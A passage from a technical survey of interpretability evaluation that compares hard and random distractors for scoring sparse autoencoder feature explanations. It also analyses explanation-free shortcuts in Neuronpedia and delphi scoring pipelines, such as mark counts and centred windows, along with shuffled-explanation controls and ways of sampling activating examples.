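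A program can compare such a pattern with a lot of text using little compute, which makes it practical to measure precision. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was almost always right but missed nearly half of the activations. Another feature's pattern had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Gao and colleagues also used the patterns to compare dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest coefficients had more than 1.5 times the recall of ordinary ReLU dictionaries of the same size and similar sparsity, with only slightly lower precision.

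However, a token pattern can't express "legal terms" or "sarcastic praise". To test the precision of an English explanation, researchers still need a judge, and because its time is limited, they need to use it on passages where mistakes are likely. Hard distractors are a way to find those passages.

### Passages with a similar meaning

One option is to look for passages that resemble the activating examples in meaning but don't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use a similarity-based method to find such "close negative" sentences, and report that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively. The new test exposed biases in existing interpretability methods. Ma and colleagues also report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and don't account for polysemanticity. Explanations improved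 when they were structured as a set of components and when the explainer revised them step by step along a tree of alternatives.

The two faults may well be connected. Suppose a feature fires on cooking recipes and chess openings. An explainer that has to describe both in one phrase might write "step-by-step instructions". Few random distractors are instructions, so this phrase would score well. A search for passages similar to the recipes and openings might find directions for assembling a wardrobe, which fit the phrase but don't activate the feature.

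Similar passages are most useful against explanations that name too large a subject. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label produced no activation at all. A better label named the Dart programming language and objects such as "package:flutter", and texts written from it activated the feature strongly. Random distractors would have been a weak test of the old label, because most ordinary text has nothing to do with programming. Distractors about JavaScript would probably have exposed it. (The case is one of two that the paper chose to illustrate its own method, so it doesn't indicate how common such labels are.)

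This kind of distractor does little to lower the score of an explanation that names the right word but omits the context. A search for passages similar to "don't stop now" might return "keep going" and "never give up", and a judge given the explanation "the word 'stop'" would correctly reject both. Embedding scoring had the same weakness with the "plus" feature discussed earlier.

### Passages with the same key token

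To catch context that an explanation leaves out, a program can search for passages containing the token on which the feature usually fires and keep the ones where the feature doesn't fire. For the "don't stop" neuron, this gives passages about bus stops, full stops and people who stopped for lunch. If the search finds no such passages in a large corpus, that suggests the word alone is enough to activate the feature.

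The method needs a key token, so there's no obvious way to apply it to a feature that fires on French text or a formal tone, where the activating tokens vary from passage to passage.

A test with only hard distractors can't show how far off a wrong explanation is. The second case in *SAEExplainer* is a feature for the word "Hates" in film titles, which had previously been labelled "third-person singular verbs". If every distractor contained "Hates" outside a film title, a judge would accept them all under either that label or "the word 'Hates'". Both explanations would get 0.5, although "the word 'Hates'" is much closer to the truth.

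The wrongly marked activating passages in EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing are the opposite kind of hard distractor: the subject and style match perfectly and only the token is wrong. This can expose an explanation such as "legal text" for a feature that fires only on the names of courts, because a judge would accept almost any marked token in a ruling. It rarely exposes "the word 'stop'", since an activating passage seldom contains a second "stop" for a false mark to land on. (The placement of marks can also give distractors away, which is a separate problem.)

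### Passages on which a neighbouring feature fires

Another way to find hard distractors is to compare the decoder directions of features in the dictionary. A feature's decoder direction is the vector that it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. If two features have similar directions, passages that activate only one of them can serve as hard distractors for the other. Delisle and Tan (2026) use this method in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

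Hard distractors are well suited to detecting explanations that fit a whole family of features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for rental contracts and a neighbouring one for employment contracts. The explanation "contracts" for the rental feature would score well when the distractors are random text, but a judge would wrongly accept employment contracts used as distractors.

The method is limited to distinctions that the dictionary makes. It catches "the word 'stop'" only if some neighbouring feature fires on other uses of "stop". It can also be too strict. If two features split one concept arbitrarily, no reasonable sentence will separate their passages. In dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest coefficients, a feature may also be inactive on a passage that fits its meaning, merely because enough other features were stronger there.

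### How far scores fall

Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the middle layers of eight models and scored the same explanations with random and hard distractors. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, took turns as explainer and judge. The explainer received up to ten of the strongest activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test had up to 50 activating examples, 50 random distractors and up to 50 hard ones. Each example was one target token and up to 32 tokens before it. Delisle and Tan computed AUROC from the judge's log odds of "Yes" over "No" for each example.

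The table gives the mean AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features per model.

| Model | Qwen explains, Mistral judges: random | Same, hard | Mistral explains, Qwen judges: random | Same, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
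| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Hard distractors lowered scores for every model. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen wrote the explanations, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral did. Since chance is 0.5, hard distractors removed between 30% and 40% of the margin above chance. Scores were still well above chance, so the explanations contain some information that separates a feature from its neighbours.

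The order of the models changed too. With Qwen as explainer, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.08 higher than GPT-2 on random distractors, but the two were level on hard ones. This may not mean that their features are equally well explained, because the hard distractors probably aren't equally hard for both models. The dictionary for Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 features and the one for GPT-2 has 3,072, so the larger dictionary may well contain closer neighbours, which make the test more difficult.

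Hard distractors also affect the paper's own comparison. In many models, a few extremely large activations cause most of the variation to lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that a standard dictionary rebuilds this direction from different features in each training run, and that these features often dominate the list of most important ones. Their remedy, bypass, removes the direction before training and adds it back afterwards. They then scored the 100 most important features of each dictionary, ranked by how much the model's loss rises when a feature is switched off.

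The table shows the AUROC with bypass minus the AUROC without it.

| Model | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: hard | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.257 | +0.222 | +0.050 | −0.010 |
| Pythia-160M | +0.171 | +0.079 | +0.082 | +0.026 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.181 | +0.146 | +0.074 | +0.077 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.189 | +0.109 | +0.092 | +0.014 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.201 | +0.120 | +0.113 | −0.004 |
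| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.093 | −0.181 | −0.098 | −0.198 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.040 | −0.056 | −0.038 | −0.055 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.007 | −0.018 | +0.029 | +0.003 |

In the first five models, bypass raised scores on random distractors with both explainers. On hard distractors, the average gain fell from 0.20 to 0.14 with Qwen as explainer and from 0.08 to 0.02 with Mistral. Bypass lowered the score in three of the 16 comparisons: GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B with Mistral as explainer, and Gemma-2-9B with Qwen. These drops are too small to show that bypass makes explanations worse. Delisle and Tan report 95% intervals only for random distractors, and those extend about 0.04 to 0.07 on either side, far more than the size of the drops. But a study that used only Mistral as explainer and only hard distractors would have found little benefit from bypass on most of these models.

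In one case, the hard distractors were easier than the random ones. For the most important features of the standard Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary, with Mistral as explainer, AUROC was 0.586 on random distractors and 0.625 on hard ones. This may be because many of these features help reconstruct the same dominant direction. Their decoders would then be similar even though their activating passages had little in common. Similar directions are only a proxy for similar meaning, so a study that uses them to choose hard distractors should check that those distractors lower the scores.

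### Passages written for the test

All these methods depend on what a corpus contains. A language model can instead write passages that narrowly fail to match the explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues use this approach in *From Input to Output* (2026), where their agent, DAFI, writes, tests and revises explanations of a feature for up to ten rounds. They credit the idea to Ma and colleagues' 2025 work on falsifying explanations.

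From the explanation, a model writes a set $P$ of prompts that should activate the feature and a set $B$ of closely related prompts that should not. The program then runs them and compares the activation $f(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}[f(x) > \tau], \qquad \mathrm{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \le \tau]$$

The input score is the harmonic mean of activation coverage (Act) and boundary rejection (Bnd), 2 · Act · Bnd/(Act + Bnd), which is low if either one is low. An explanation needs at least 0.8 on both to pass.

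Boundary rejection and accuracy on hard distractors test an explanation in opposite directions. In detection, the feature is known to be silent on a distractor passage, and the judge decides whether the explanation covers it. In boundary rejection, the writer makes sure that the explanation doesn't cover the prompt, and the test checks whether the feature fires. If it does, the explanation has left something out.

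For "the word 'stop'", the boundary prompts might contain "halt" or "pause". The neuron would be silent on all of them, giving a perfect boundary rejection of 1.0. But the explanation would score low on activation coverage, because most sentences that a model writes with "stop" lack "don't" or "can't" before it. If one in five had either, activation coverage would be 0.2 and the input score 0.33. So this scheme relies on activation coverage to catch broad explanations, and a high boundary rejection alone doesn't show that an explanation is precise.

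Liu and colleagues nevertheless take low boundary rejection as a sign that the explanation also covers neighbouring contexts, so the agent adds explicit exclusions. This makes sense if the explanation is so vague that the writer can't tell where it ends and produces "boundary" prompts that fall inside it.

DAFI was tested on Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 features. The table compares it with SAGE, an earlier agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent.

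| Method | Features | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 97.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% |

DAFI leads SAGE by 18 points on boundary rejection but only 7 points on activation coverage. Part of the lead probably comes from the set-up, because DAFI receives both scores as feedback, may replace the test prompts between rounds, and keeps the best round. Its final scores therefore depend on how well it can optimise this particular test as well as on how good its explanations are. Testing the explanations on new prompts from a different writer would separate the two.

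In a larger run with 250 features, explanations captured boundaries less well in later layers. Before revision, mean boundary rejection was 0.94 in layer 0 and 0.74 in layer 24. After revision, it was at least 0.90 in all five layers tested. Liu and colleagues observe that layer 0 features often respond to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, which may be easier to define precisely than meanings.

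For one feature in layer 18, the first explanation mixed the narrow idea of something being "added" with a broader set of words about supplements. After five rounds of revision, it covered expressions of adding in several languages, such as "added", "append" and "bolt on", and explicitly excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The revised explanation had an input score of 1.0, the maximum.

DAFI also explains which words a feature makes the model more likely to produce, and an early version of that score had its own recall bias. The score was based on the share of the ten most strongly promoted words that the explanation covered, so a broad explanation could score highly even when the words had little in common. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding words that the feature suppresses, which play the same role as hard distractors, and subtracting points when the explanation covered them too.

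*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used written counterexamples to test features that supposedly represent reasoning. A language model looked for text without reasoning that still activated a feature, and for paraphrases of reasoning that no longer did. Text of the first kind shows that the feature also responds to something else. A paraphrase that no longer activates the feature shows that "reasoning" is too broad a description, and that the feature may depend on particular words.

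A model can write a passage that defeats an explanation but that hardly any person would write, and nobody knows how often such passages occur in real text. The results also depend on which model writes the passages, since a weak one may miss the boundary that matters.

### Whether hard distractors are fair

The doubt about written passages applies to some degree to all hard distractors, because they aren't representative of ordinary text. In the example, "stop" appears in 0.2% of natural contexts but in every context in the hard test. A researcher who used the explanation to search for the neuron's activating contexts could cut 10,000 candidates to 20 without losing any, which makes activating contexts 500 times more common than in a random sample. The explanation is therefore useful for search, even though its score of 0.5 on the hard test makes it look worthless.

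An explanation may also score badly on a hard test because of a gap in the feature itself. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that features can fail to fire on text that closely resembles their activating examples in meaning. Suppose a feature fires on most passages about tourism but misses some for no clear reason. A search for similar passages on which the feature doesn't fire will collect those misses, and "tourism" will score badly even though no better short description exists. The explanation does mispredict these passages, but the low score isn't a sign that the explainer was careless.

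Another objection is that the level of the score depends on how the study finds its distractors. If a share $h$ of the distractors contain "stop" and the rest don't, balanced accuracy for the explanation "the word 'stop'" is $1 - h/2$. A study can therefore get any score between 0.5 and 1.0 for the same explanation by changing the mix. Retrieval settings, dictionary size and the choice of writer have similar effects.

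These objections are good reasons not to replace random distractors with hard ones, and not to compare hard scores between studies that found their distractors differently. They matter much less when a study compares two explanations of the same feature on the same items. If "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" gets 1.0 and "the word 'stop'" gets 0.5, the difference is real even if the absolute scores are open to dispute. Reporting the random score as well helps keep readers from mistaking a useful approximation for a worthless explanation.

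When distractors come from a corpus, a program can also partly correct for their being unrepresentative by counting how often that type of passage occurs and weighting the errors accordingly. Suppose a revised explanation, "'stop' in a plea or command", still covers every activating context, and the judge wrongly accepts 10 of 100 distractors that contain "stop". Balanced accuracy on the hard test is 0.95. In natural text, though, there are 19 non-activating "stop" contexts for each activating one, so the judge would make about 1.9 false acceptances for every correct one. The explanation's precision is therefore at most about 34%, and lower if the judge also accepts some text without "stop".

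## Scores obtained without reading the explanation

The way a program builds a test item can reveal the answer, whatever the text is about. If every distractor in a fuzzing test had three marked tokens and every activating example had one, a judge could get a perfect score by counting marks, and the score would contain no information about the explanation.

Chen measured how well such shortcuts work in public scoring pipelines. The approach comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer on most of ten datasets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) attributes such results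 to habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, who might, for example, use "not" more often when asked for a contradiction. Researchers still run this check. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models had F1 scores of 77% to 88% with both sentences but only 21% to 29% with the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Chen's explanation-free rules use even less information. They can use token positions, the marks and the passage each token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words of the test item. Experiments that vary a pipeline's settings, like those of van der Ben and colleagues, can't detect a cue that is present under every setting, because it adds no variation to the scores.

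### Counting the marks

Most of Chen's fuzzing data come from Neuronpedia, which stores the judges' verdicts for a dictionary trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Chen drew 500 features at random. These features had 1,001 stored runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A run has 20 activating examples and five distractors, each normally 17 tokens long.

On an activating example, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. On each distractor, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens per activating example, rounded up. A token counts as active at any value above zero, so this average includes tokens too weak to be marked in the activating examples. Suppose the activations in a passage are 2 on "don't", 10 on "stop" and 1 on "now". Only "stop" reaches the threshold of 3, but three tokens are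 active. If all the activating examples look like this, each has one mark and each distractor has three.

According to *eleuther_fuzz*, Neuronpedia's description of this score, distractors have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as activating examples. But Chen found an average of 3.6 highlights on distractors and 1.9 on activating examples. In 27 newer runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, with passages of 127 tokens, the averages were 19.9 and 9.2.

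Chen's count rule outputs "yes" whenever an item's number of marks differs from the number on the distractors. The table compares its balanced accuracy with those of the stored judges and three other rules.

| Rule for answering "yes" | GPT-2, 1,001 runs | Gemma, 27 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mark count differs from the distractors' count | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| The centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.552 |
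| The marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| Fewer marks than the largest count in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Stored judges, using the explanation | 0.838 | 0.794 |

The count rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it the distractors' mark count, which a judge never receives. The last two rules in the table do not use that number. The largest count in a run is a good substitute, since the two were equal in 875 of the 1,001 GPT-2 runs.

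Chen thought of these two rules only after seeing the data, which tends to inflate a rule's score, so a second test used 500 new features from the same dictionary with both rules fixed in advance. The largest-count rule scored 0.902 and the unbroken-span rule 0.913, against 0.844 for the stored judges. On the Gemma runs, neither rule is clearly better than the judges. The largest-count rule leads by 0.044, but the 95% interval runs from −0.134 to 0.171.

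A small change can make a rule of this kind score far below chance. Answering "yes" when the mark count differs from the *most common* count in the run gives 0.173 on GPT-2, probably because 20 of the 25 items are activating examples, so the most common count is usually theirs.

The centre rule depends on an accident in the code. The program resets its random number generator to the same seed before it places the marks, so distractors with the same number of marks have them in the same positions, which almost never include the centre. If the positions were truly random, the centre rule would score 0.880, still above the judges' average of 0.838, but it would win only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which chance could explain.

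Neuronpedia stores the verdicts but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the scoring code. To check the reconstruction, Chen ran the version of the code that Neuronpedia currently specifies on all 2,030 stored runs in the study. This version produced the same marks as the reconstruction on all 50,699 items and reproduced the stored order of the items in every run. That order depends on the seed and on the distractors' mark count, and when the mark count was off by one, the order matched in only 18% of runs. The exact version Neuronpedia was running when it made the scores is unknown, but these checks make a different mark count unlikely.

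The current version of delphi always marks position 24 in a 32-token distractor, while only 4.3% of activating examples have a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" when position 24 is unmarked scores 0.978. SAEBench also centres its windows, but *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports that the judge sees them without highlights, so a rule based on marks can't be used. *DECODE* (2026), a tool that uses Neuronpedia data, compares correctly marked activating tokens with randomly marked non-activating ones. Random positions don't prevent the problem unless the number of marks also matches between activating and non-activating examples.

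### The most that marks can give away

There is a simple limit on how well any mark-only rule can do. Let $P_+(k)$ be the share of activating examples with $k$ marks, $P_-(k)$ the share of distractors with $k$ marks, and $g(k)$ the probability that the rule answers "yes" to an item with $k$ marks. The rule accepts a share $\sum_k g(k)P_+(k)$ of the activating examples and $\sum_k g(k)P_-(k)$ of the distractors, so its balanced accuracy is

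$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_k g(k)\,[P_+(k) - P_-(k)]\Big)$$

A "yes" at a given $k$ raises the sum if that number of marks is more common among activating examples, and lowers it if it is more common among distractors. The best rule therefore answers "yes" exactly where $P_+(k)$ is larger. The sum of those positive differences is the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Hence

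$$\mathrm{BA} \le \frac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

In a Neuronpedia run, all distractors have the same number of marks, so $\mathrm{TV}$ is 1 minus the share of activating examples that also have that number. Of the roughly 10,000 activating examples of the 500 features, 613 (6.1%) do. The bound is therefore (1 + 0.939)/2 = 0.969. The count rule reaches it, so no other rule based on the number of marks could do better on these runs.

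The same argument holds for the exact positions of the marks and any other property of an item's construction. If the property has the same distribution in both groups, $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 and every rule based only on it scores 0.5 on average. A test-builder can achieve this by copying the marks of activating examples onto the distractors.

Ruling out one rule doesn't rule out others, however. When Chen centred delphi's windows, the position-24 rule fell to 0.491, but a rule based on an additional mark at position 31 got 0.994. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an extreme example from language inference. Each hypothesis appears three times, once with each correct answer, and the premise is the answer written out as a word. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't beat chance, so the dataset passes the check, yet a model that sees both sentences can solve it without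 any inference. Explanation-free rules likewise don't cover cues in the text itself that separate activating examples from random distractors. Addressing that problem requires hard distractors.

### Windows cut around the peak

The second cue, the position of the strongest activation, affects simulation. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of activating examples the peak falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. Chen's centre prior predicts 1 for the ninth token of every window and 0 for all others. These predictions have an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

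Chen also derives a formula for this score. If the feature fires only on centre tokens,

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of tokens that are in the centre and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Suppose a test has 20 activating windows with equally strong peaks and five silent ones. Then $\pi$ is 1/17 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, so the centre prior gets 0.89 whatever the feature means. The real figure is lower because other tokens fire as well and the peaks vary in strength.

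Real judges did worse on the same kind of snippet. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.386 in simulation, and Jev, the judge in most of Chen's simulation experiments, got 0.478. Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe announced in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev takes typed questions, such as a choice among options or a rating on a scale, and returns structured values instead of free text. Chen asked it to rate each token on a ten-level scale, from no connection with the explanation to the strongest instance of it, and used the expected level as the prediction. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's architecture or training data.

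Random cropping removes the position cue. Chen ran GPT-2 small on web text. For each feature, Chen cut 64-token windows around five activating occurrences, placing the peak at a uniformly random position in each window, and added five random windows. Across the 49 features in this set, the centre prior's average correlation was 0.003. The best single position for all features, chosen afterwards, had an average correlation of 0.015.

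Chen had earlier tried to fix the problem by joining four stored snippets into one longer passage, but this only moved the peaks to the centre of each snippet. A rule that predicted those four positions scored 0.496, slightly higher than Jev's 0.476.

New windows also need the special token that marks the start of a text. Without it, the first real token gets an abnormally large internal vector and, in the median case, 84% of the dictionary's total activation. When Chen recomputed activations without the start token, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was present.

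Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored snippets to 0.331 on the random-offset windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The random-offset windows removed the position cue, but they were also longer and a larger share of them were distractors, so any of these changes could have lowered the scores. Chen therefore cropped the same activating occurrences in four ways for 43 features.

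| Position of the peak | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shorter windows raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006. Jev therefore gained nothing from the position cue, even though a rule that used only that cue would have scored higher than Jev. Window length may not explain the whole original gap of 0.147, and the different share of distractors could explain some of the rest. Chen didn't run the second judge planned for this experiment, and other judges may behave differently.

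### Strong passages and random passages

The third cue comes from the top-and-random mix, where a judge gets credit just for recognising the strong passages. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this sampling makes correlation behave more like recall, and that this explains why Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found low F1 scores for explanations with very high correlations.

To measure how large the effect can be, Chen took 400 neurons from the GPT-2 XL data released by Bills and colleagues and gave every token in a passage the same prediction, the passage's true mean activation. This sequence-mean oracle scored 0.288 on average, compared with 0.160 for the published GPT-4 simulations. Its score is the highest possible for predictions that are constant within each passage, but a judge couldn't use this method because it requires the true activations.

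A cruder rule needs no activations, only the order of the passages in OpenAI's files, which list the five strongest first. The rule predicts 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere. It gets 0.227 and scores higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue.

The overall correlation can be split into a part from within passages and a part from between them. Write each true activation as its passage's mean plus a deviation from that mean, and do the same for the predictions. Within a passage the deviations add up to zero, so when the correlation formula multiplies deviations by passage means, those products cancel. Only deviations times deviations and means times means remain, which gives

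$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta} + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between the two sets of deviations, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the two sets of passage means, with longer passages counting more. The share of the variation that lies between passages is $\eta^2$ for the true activations and $\hat{\eta}^2$ for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each passage has $\hat{\eta} = 1$, so the term with $r_w$ vanishes and the score is $r_b\,\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$. The oracle reaches this maximum because it predicts each passage's mean exactly.

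For example, if two four-token passages have true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, then $\eta^2$ is 1/7.

| Prediction | Within-passage part | Between-passage part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every token of the first passage | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 on the first token of the first passage | −0.29 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 10 on the third token of the first passage | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

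All three predictions mark the right passage, but only the last marks the right token. A judge that picks the wrong token scores lower than one that marks the whole passage.

An explanation can fairly get credit for identifying the passages where a neuron fires. If a neuron fires in legal documents, the explanation "legal documents" is useful even if it doesn't specify the words. But the overall score doesn't show how much of the credit comes from identifying passages. When Jev and GPT-4 used the same explanations for the 400 neurons, Jev's average correlation was 0.197 and GPT-4's was 0.160. Of the 0.037 difference, 0.027 came from between passages and 0.010 from within them. The rank correlations with the true activations were 0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4, too close to separate the two judges.

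Both judges scored below the oracle, so we can't tell from their overall scores alone whether they located active tokens. Their within-passage correlations ($r_w$) are better evidence, because a prediction that is constant within passages scores zero on this measure. The average $r_w$ was 0.165 for Jev and 0.143 for GPT-4. On the random-offset windows, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from within passages.

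### Shuffled explanations

Another control is to give the judge an explanation written for a different feature. The test items and any cues in them stay the same, so any drop in score must come from the explanation. The scores in the table are correlations, except in the last row, which gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge and test | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation, random-offset windows | 0.331 | 0.013 |
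| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation, random-offset windows | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, simulation, OpenAI neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 8B, simulation, OpenAI neurons | 0.072 | 0.030 |
| Jev, detection, 50 GPT-2 features | 0.803 | 0.504 |

On the random-offset windows, Jev scored higher with the real explanation than with a shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. This control can also show that a judge doesn't use the explanations. Two versions of Laya, an open model that answers typed questions like Jev, scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the OpenAI neurons, and neither did measurably better with real explanations than with shuffled ones.

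Chen counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and the score with a shuffled explanation does not beat that rule. Chen wants studies to report the best such rule beside each score. The stored GPT-2 fuzzing scores fail the first test, because 0.838 is below the count rule's 0.969. On the random-offset windows, Jev clearly beats every fixed-position rule. It also beats the sequence-mean oracle, which scores 0.166 there, on 34 of 49 features, but the oracle result is not significant after correcting for the number of tests Chen ran.

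The first requirement seems too strict as a test of whether a judge uses the explanation at all. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, randomly assigned explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection and −0.02 on simulation, while real explanations reached 0.76 on fuzzing. A judge that only counted marks would have scored equally well with either kind of explanation, so the fuzzing scores must depend considerably on the explanations, whatever score counting alone would get on those items.

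But the shuffled control isn't enough either. Suppose a judge accepts an item only if the text fits the explanation and few tokens are marked. Given a shuffled explanation, it would reject almost everything and score about 0.5. Given the real one, it would use the marks to reject distractors it would otherwise have accepted, so its score would be too high. Testing for this requires changing only the marks.

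### Whether the judges use the marks

Chen first checked the stored verdicts for signs that the judges used the cues. If a judge relied on the centre cue, it should more often reject activating examples whose centre token is unmarked. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted these 295 examples 24 percentage points less often than other activating examples in the same runs. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 4 points, which could be chance. Neither judge was less likely to accept the 613 activating examples with the same number of marks as the distractors, so there is no sign that either counted marks.

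The result for Gemini isn't conclusive, because examples with an unmarked centre may be harder. But Llama had much less trouble with the same examples, so difficulty could explain the result only if it affected Gemini far more than Llama.

Chen tested the effect of the marks directly by giving each distractor the marks of an activating example of the same length and rescoring the items, with the text, explanation, order and random seed unchanged. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the centre rule's from 0.979 to 0.494. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran locally, changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). The marks therefore contributed practically nothing to its average of 0.861 on the original items, even though a rule that used only the marks would have scored higher.

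Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge that may have used the centre cue, was no longer available, so Chen replaced it with Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's score rose by 0.028 because it correctly rejected more distractors, so the original marks had, if anything, made its task harder. This result is less reliable than Llama's because the program couldn't parse a quarter of Gemma's replies.

A model trained on cued data may behave differently. Chen trained a small text encoder to predict which tokens fire in the stored snippets of 360 features. On 100 other features, it scored 0.526 with explanations, and a copy trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the random-offset windows, the version with explanations fell to 0.193. The encoder made some use of explanations, since a shuffled one reduced its score to 31% of the original. Still, a small judge trained on such snippets could easily learn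 mostly what a typical snippet looks like.

### Whether comparisons change

Most studies use these scores to make comparisons, so a cue distorts the results only if it raises some scores more than others. The count rule's score ranges from 0.925 to 0.969 across five dictionaries on similar items, a wider spread than some published differences between dictionaries.

Chen could test one such difference, the 0.03 lead in fuzzing score that Paulo and colleagues found for the larger of two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. The count rule scores 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary, so a judge that followed the cue would have narrowed the published gap. When Chen rescored both dictionaries with Llama and matched marks, the gap changed by only 0.004. But even before the marks were matched, Llama's score for the larger dictionary was 0.025 lower than for the smaller one, with an interval that includes zero.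 The experiment therefore shows that the marks didn't affect this judge's comparison, but it doesn't confirm the published order.

Chen also compared two explainers with Jev as the judge. Explanations by GPT-4o mini scored higher than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 0.098 on the stored snippets and by 0.062 on the random-offset windows. The second difference could be chance, since GPT-4o mini scored higher on only 30 of 49 features. Ten windows were too few to choose the best explanation of a single feature. The highest-scoring explanation differed between the two sets of windows for 29% of features, and it differed between two halves of the same set about as often.

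The remaining test checked whether the cue had put the features in the wrong order. Chen decided in advance to report harm if Jev's scores on the stored snippets correlated more strongly with the centre prior's scores than with Jev's own scores on the random-offset windows, by a margin too large to be chance. The rank correlations were 0.512 with the centre prior and 0.732 with the random-offset scores, so the test didn't show harm.

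It is unclear how reassuring this is, because we don't know whether the test can detect a real reordering of the features. Chen checked the test by planting a cue in real data, inserting the centre token of each window a second time. This raised Jev's average score by 0.063, but the test did not detect harm in any of 600 trials in which between a quarter and three quarters of the features had the cue. The cue had hardly changed the order of the features, so there was little for the test to detect.

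## Which activating examples are shown, and how many

A study needs one sample of activating examples for the explainer and another for the test. The explainer's sample affects what the explanation covers, and the test sample affects which of the explanation's mistakes lower its score.

Suppose an explanation fits the strongest 60% of a feature's activating passages and none of the rest, and the judge rejects every distractor. Balanced accuracy is 1.0 if the test contains only passages from that 60%, but (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.80 if it samples evenly from all the activating passages.

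### Top, uniform and stratified samples

Top-activating sampling ranks passages by the feature's highest activation in each and takes the first few. Uniform sampling picks at random from all passages on which the feature activates. Stratified sampling sorts those passages by activation, splits them into ten equal groups (deciles), and takes the same number from each. Uniform and stratified samples therefore contain the same mix of activation levels on average, and stratification only reduces how much that mix varies by chance.

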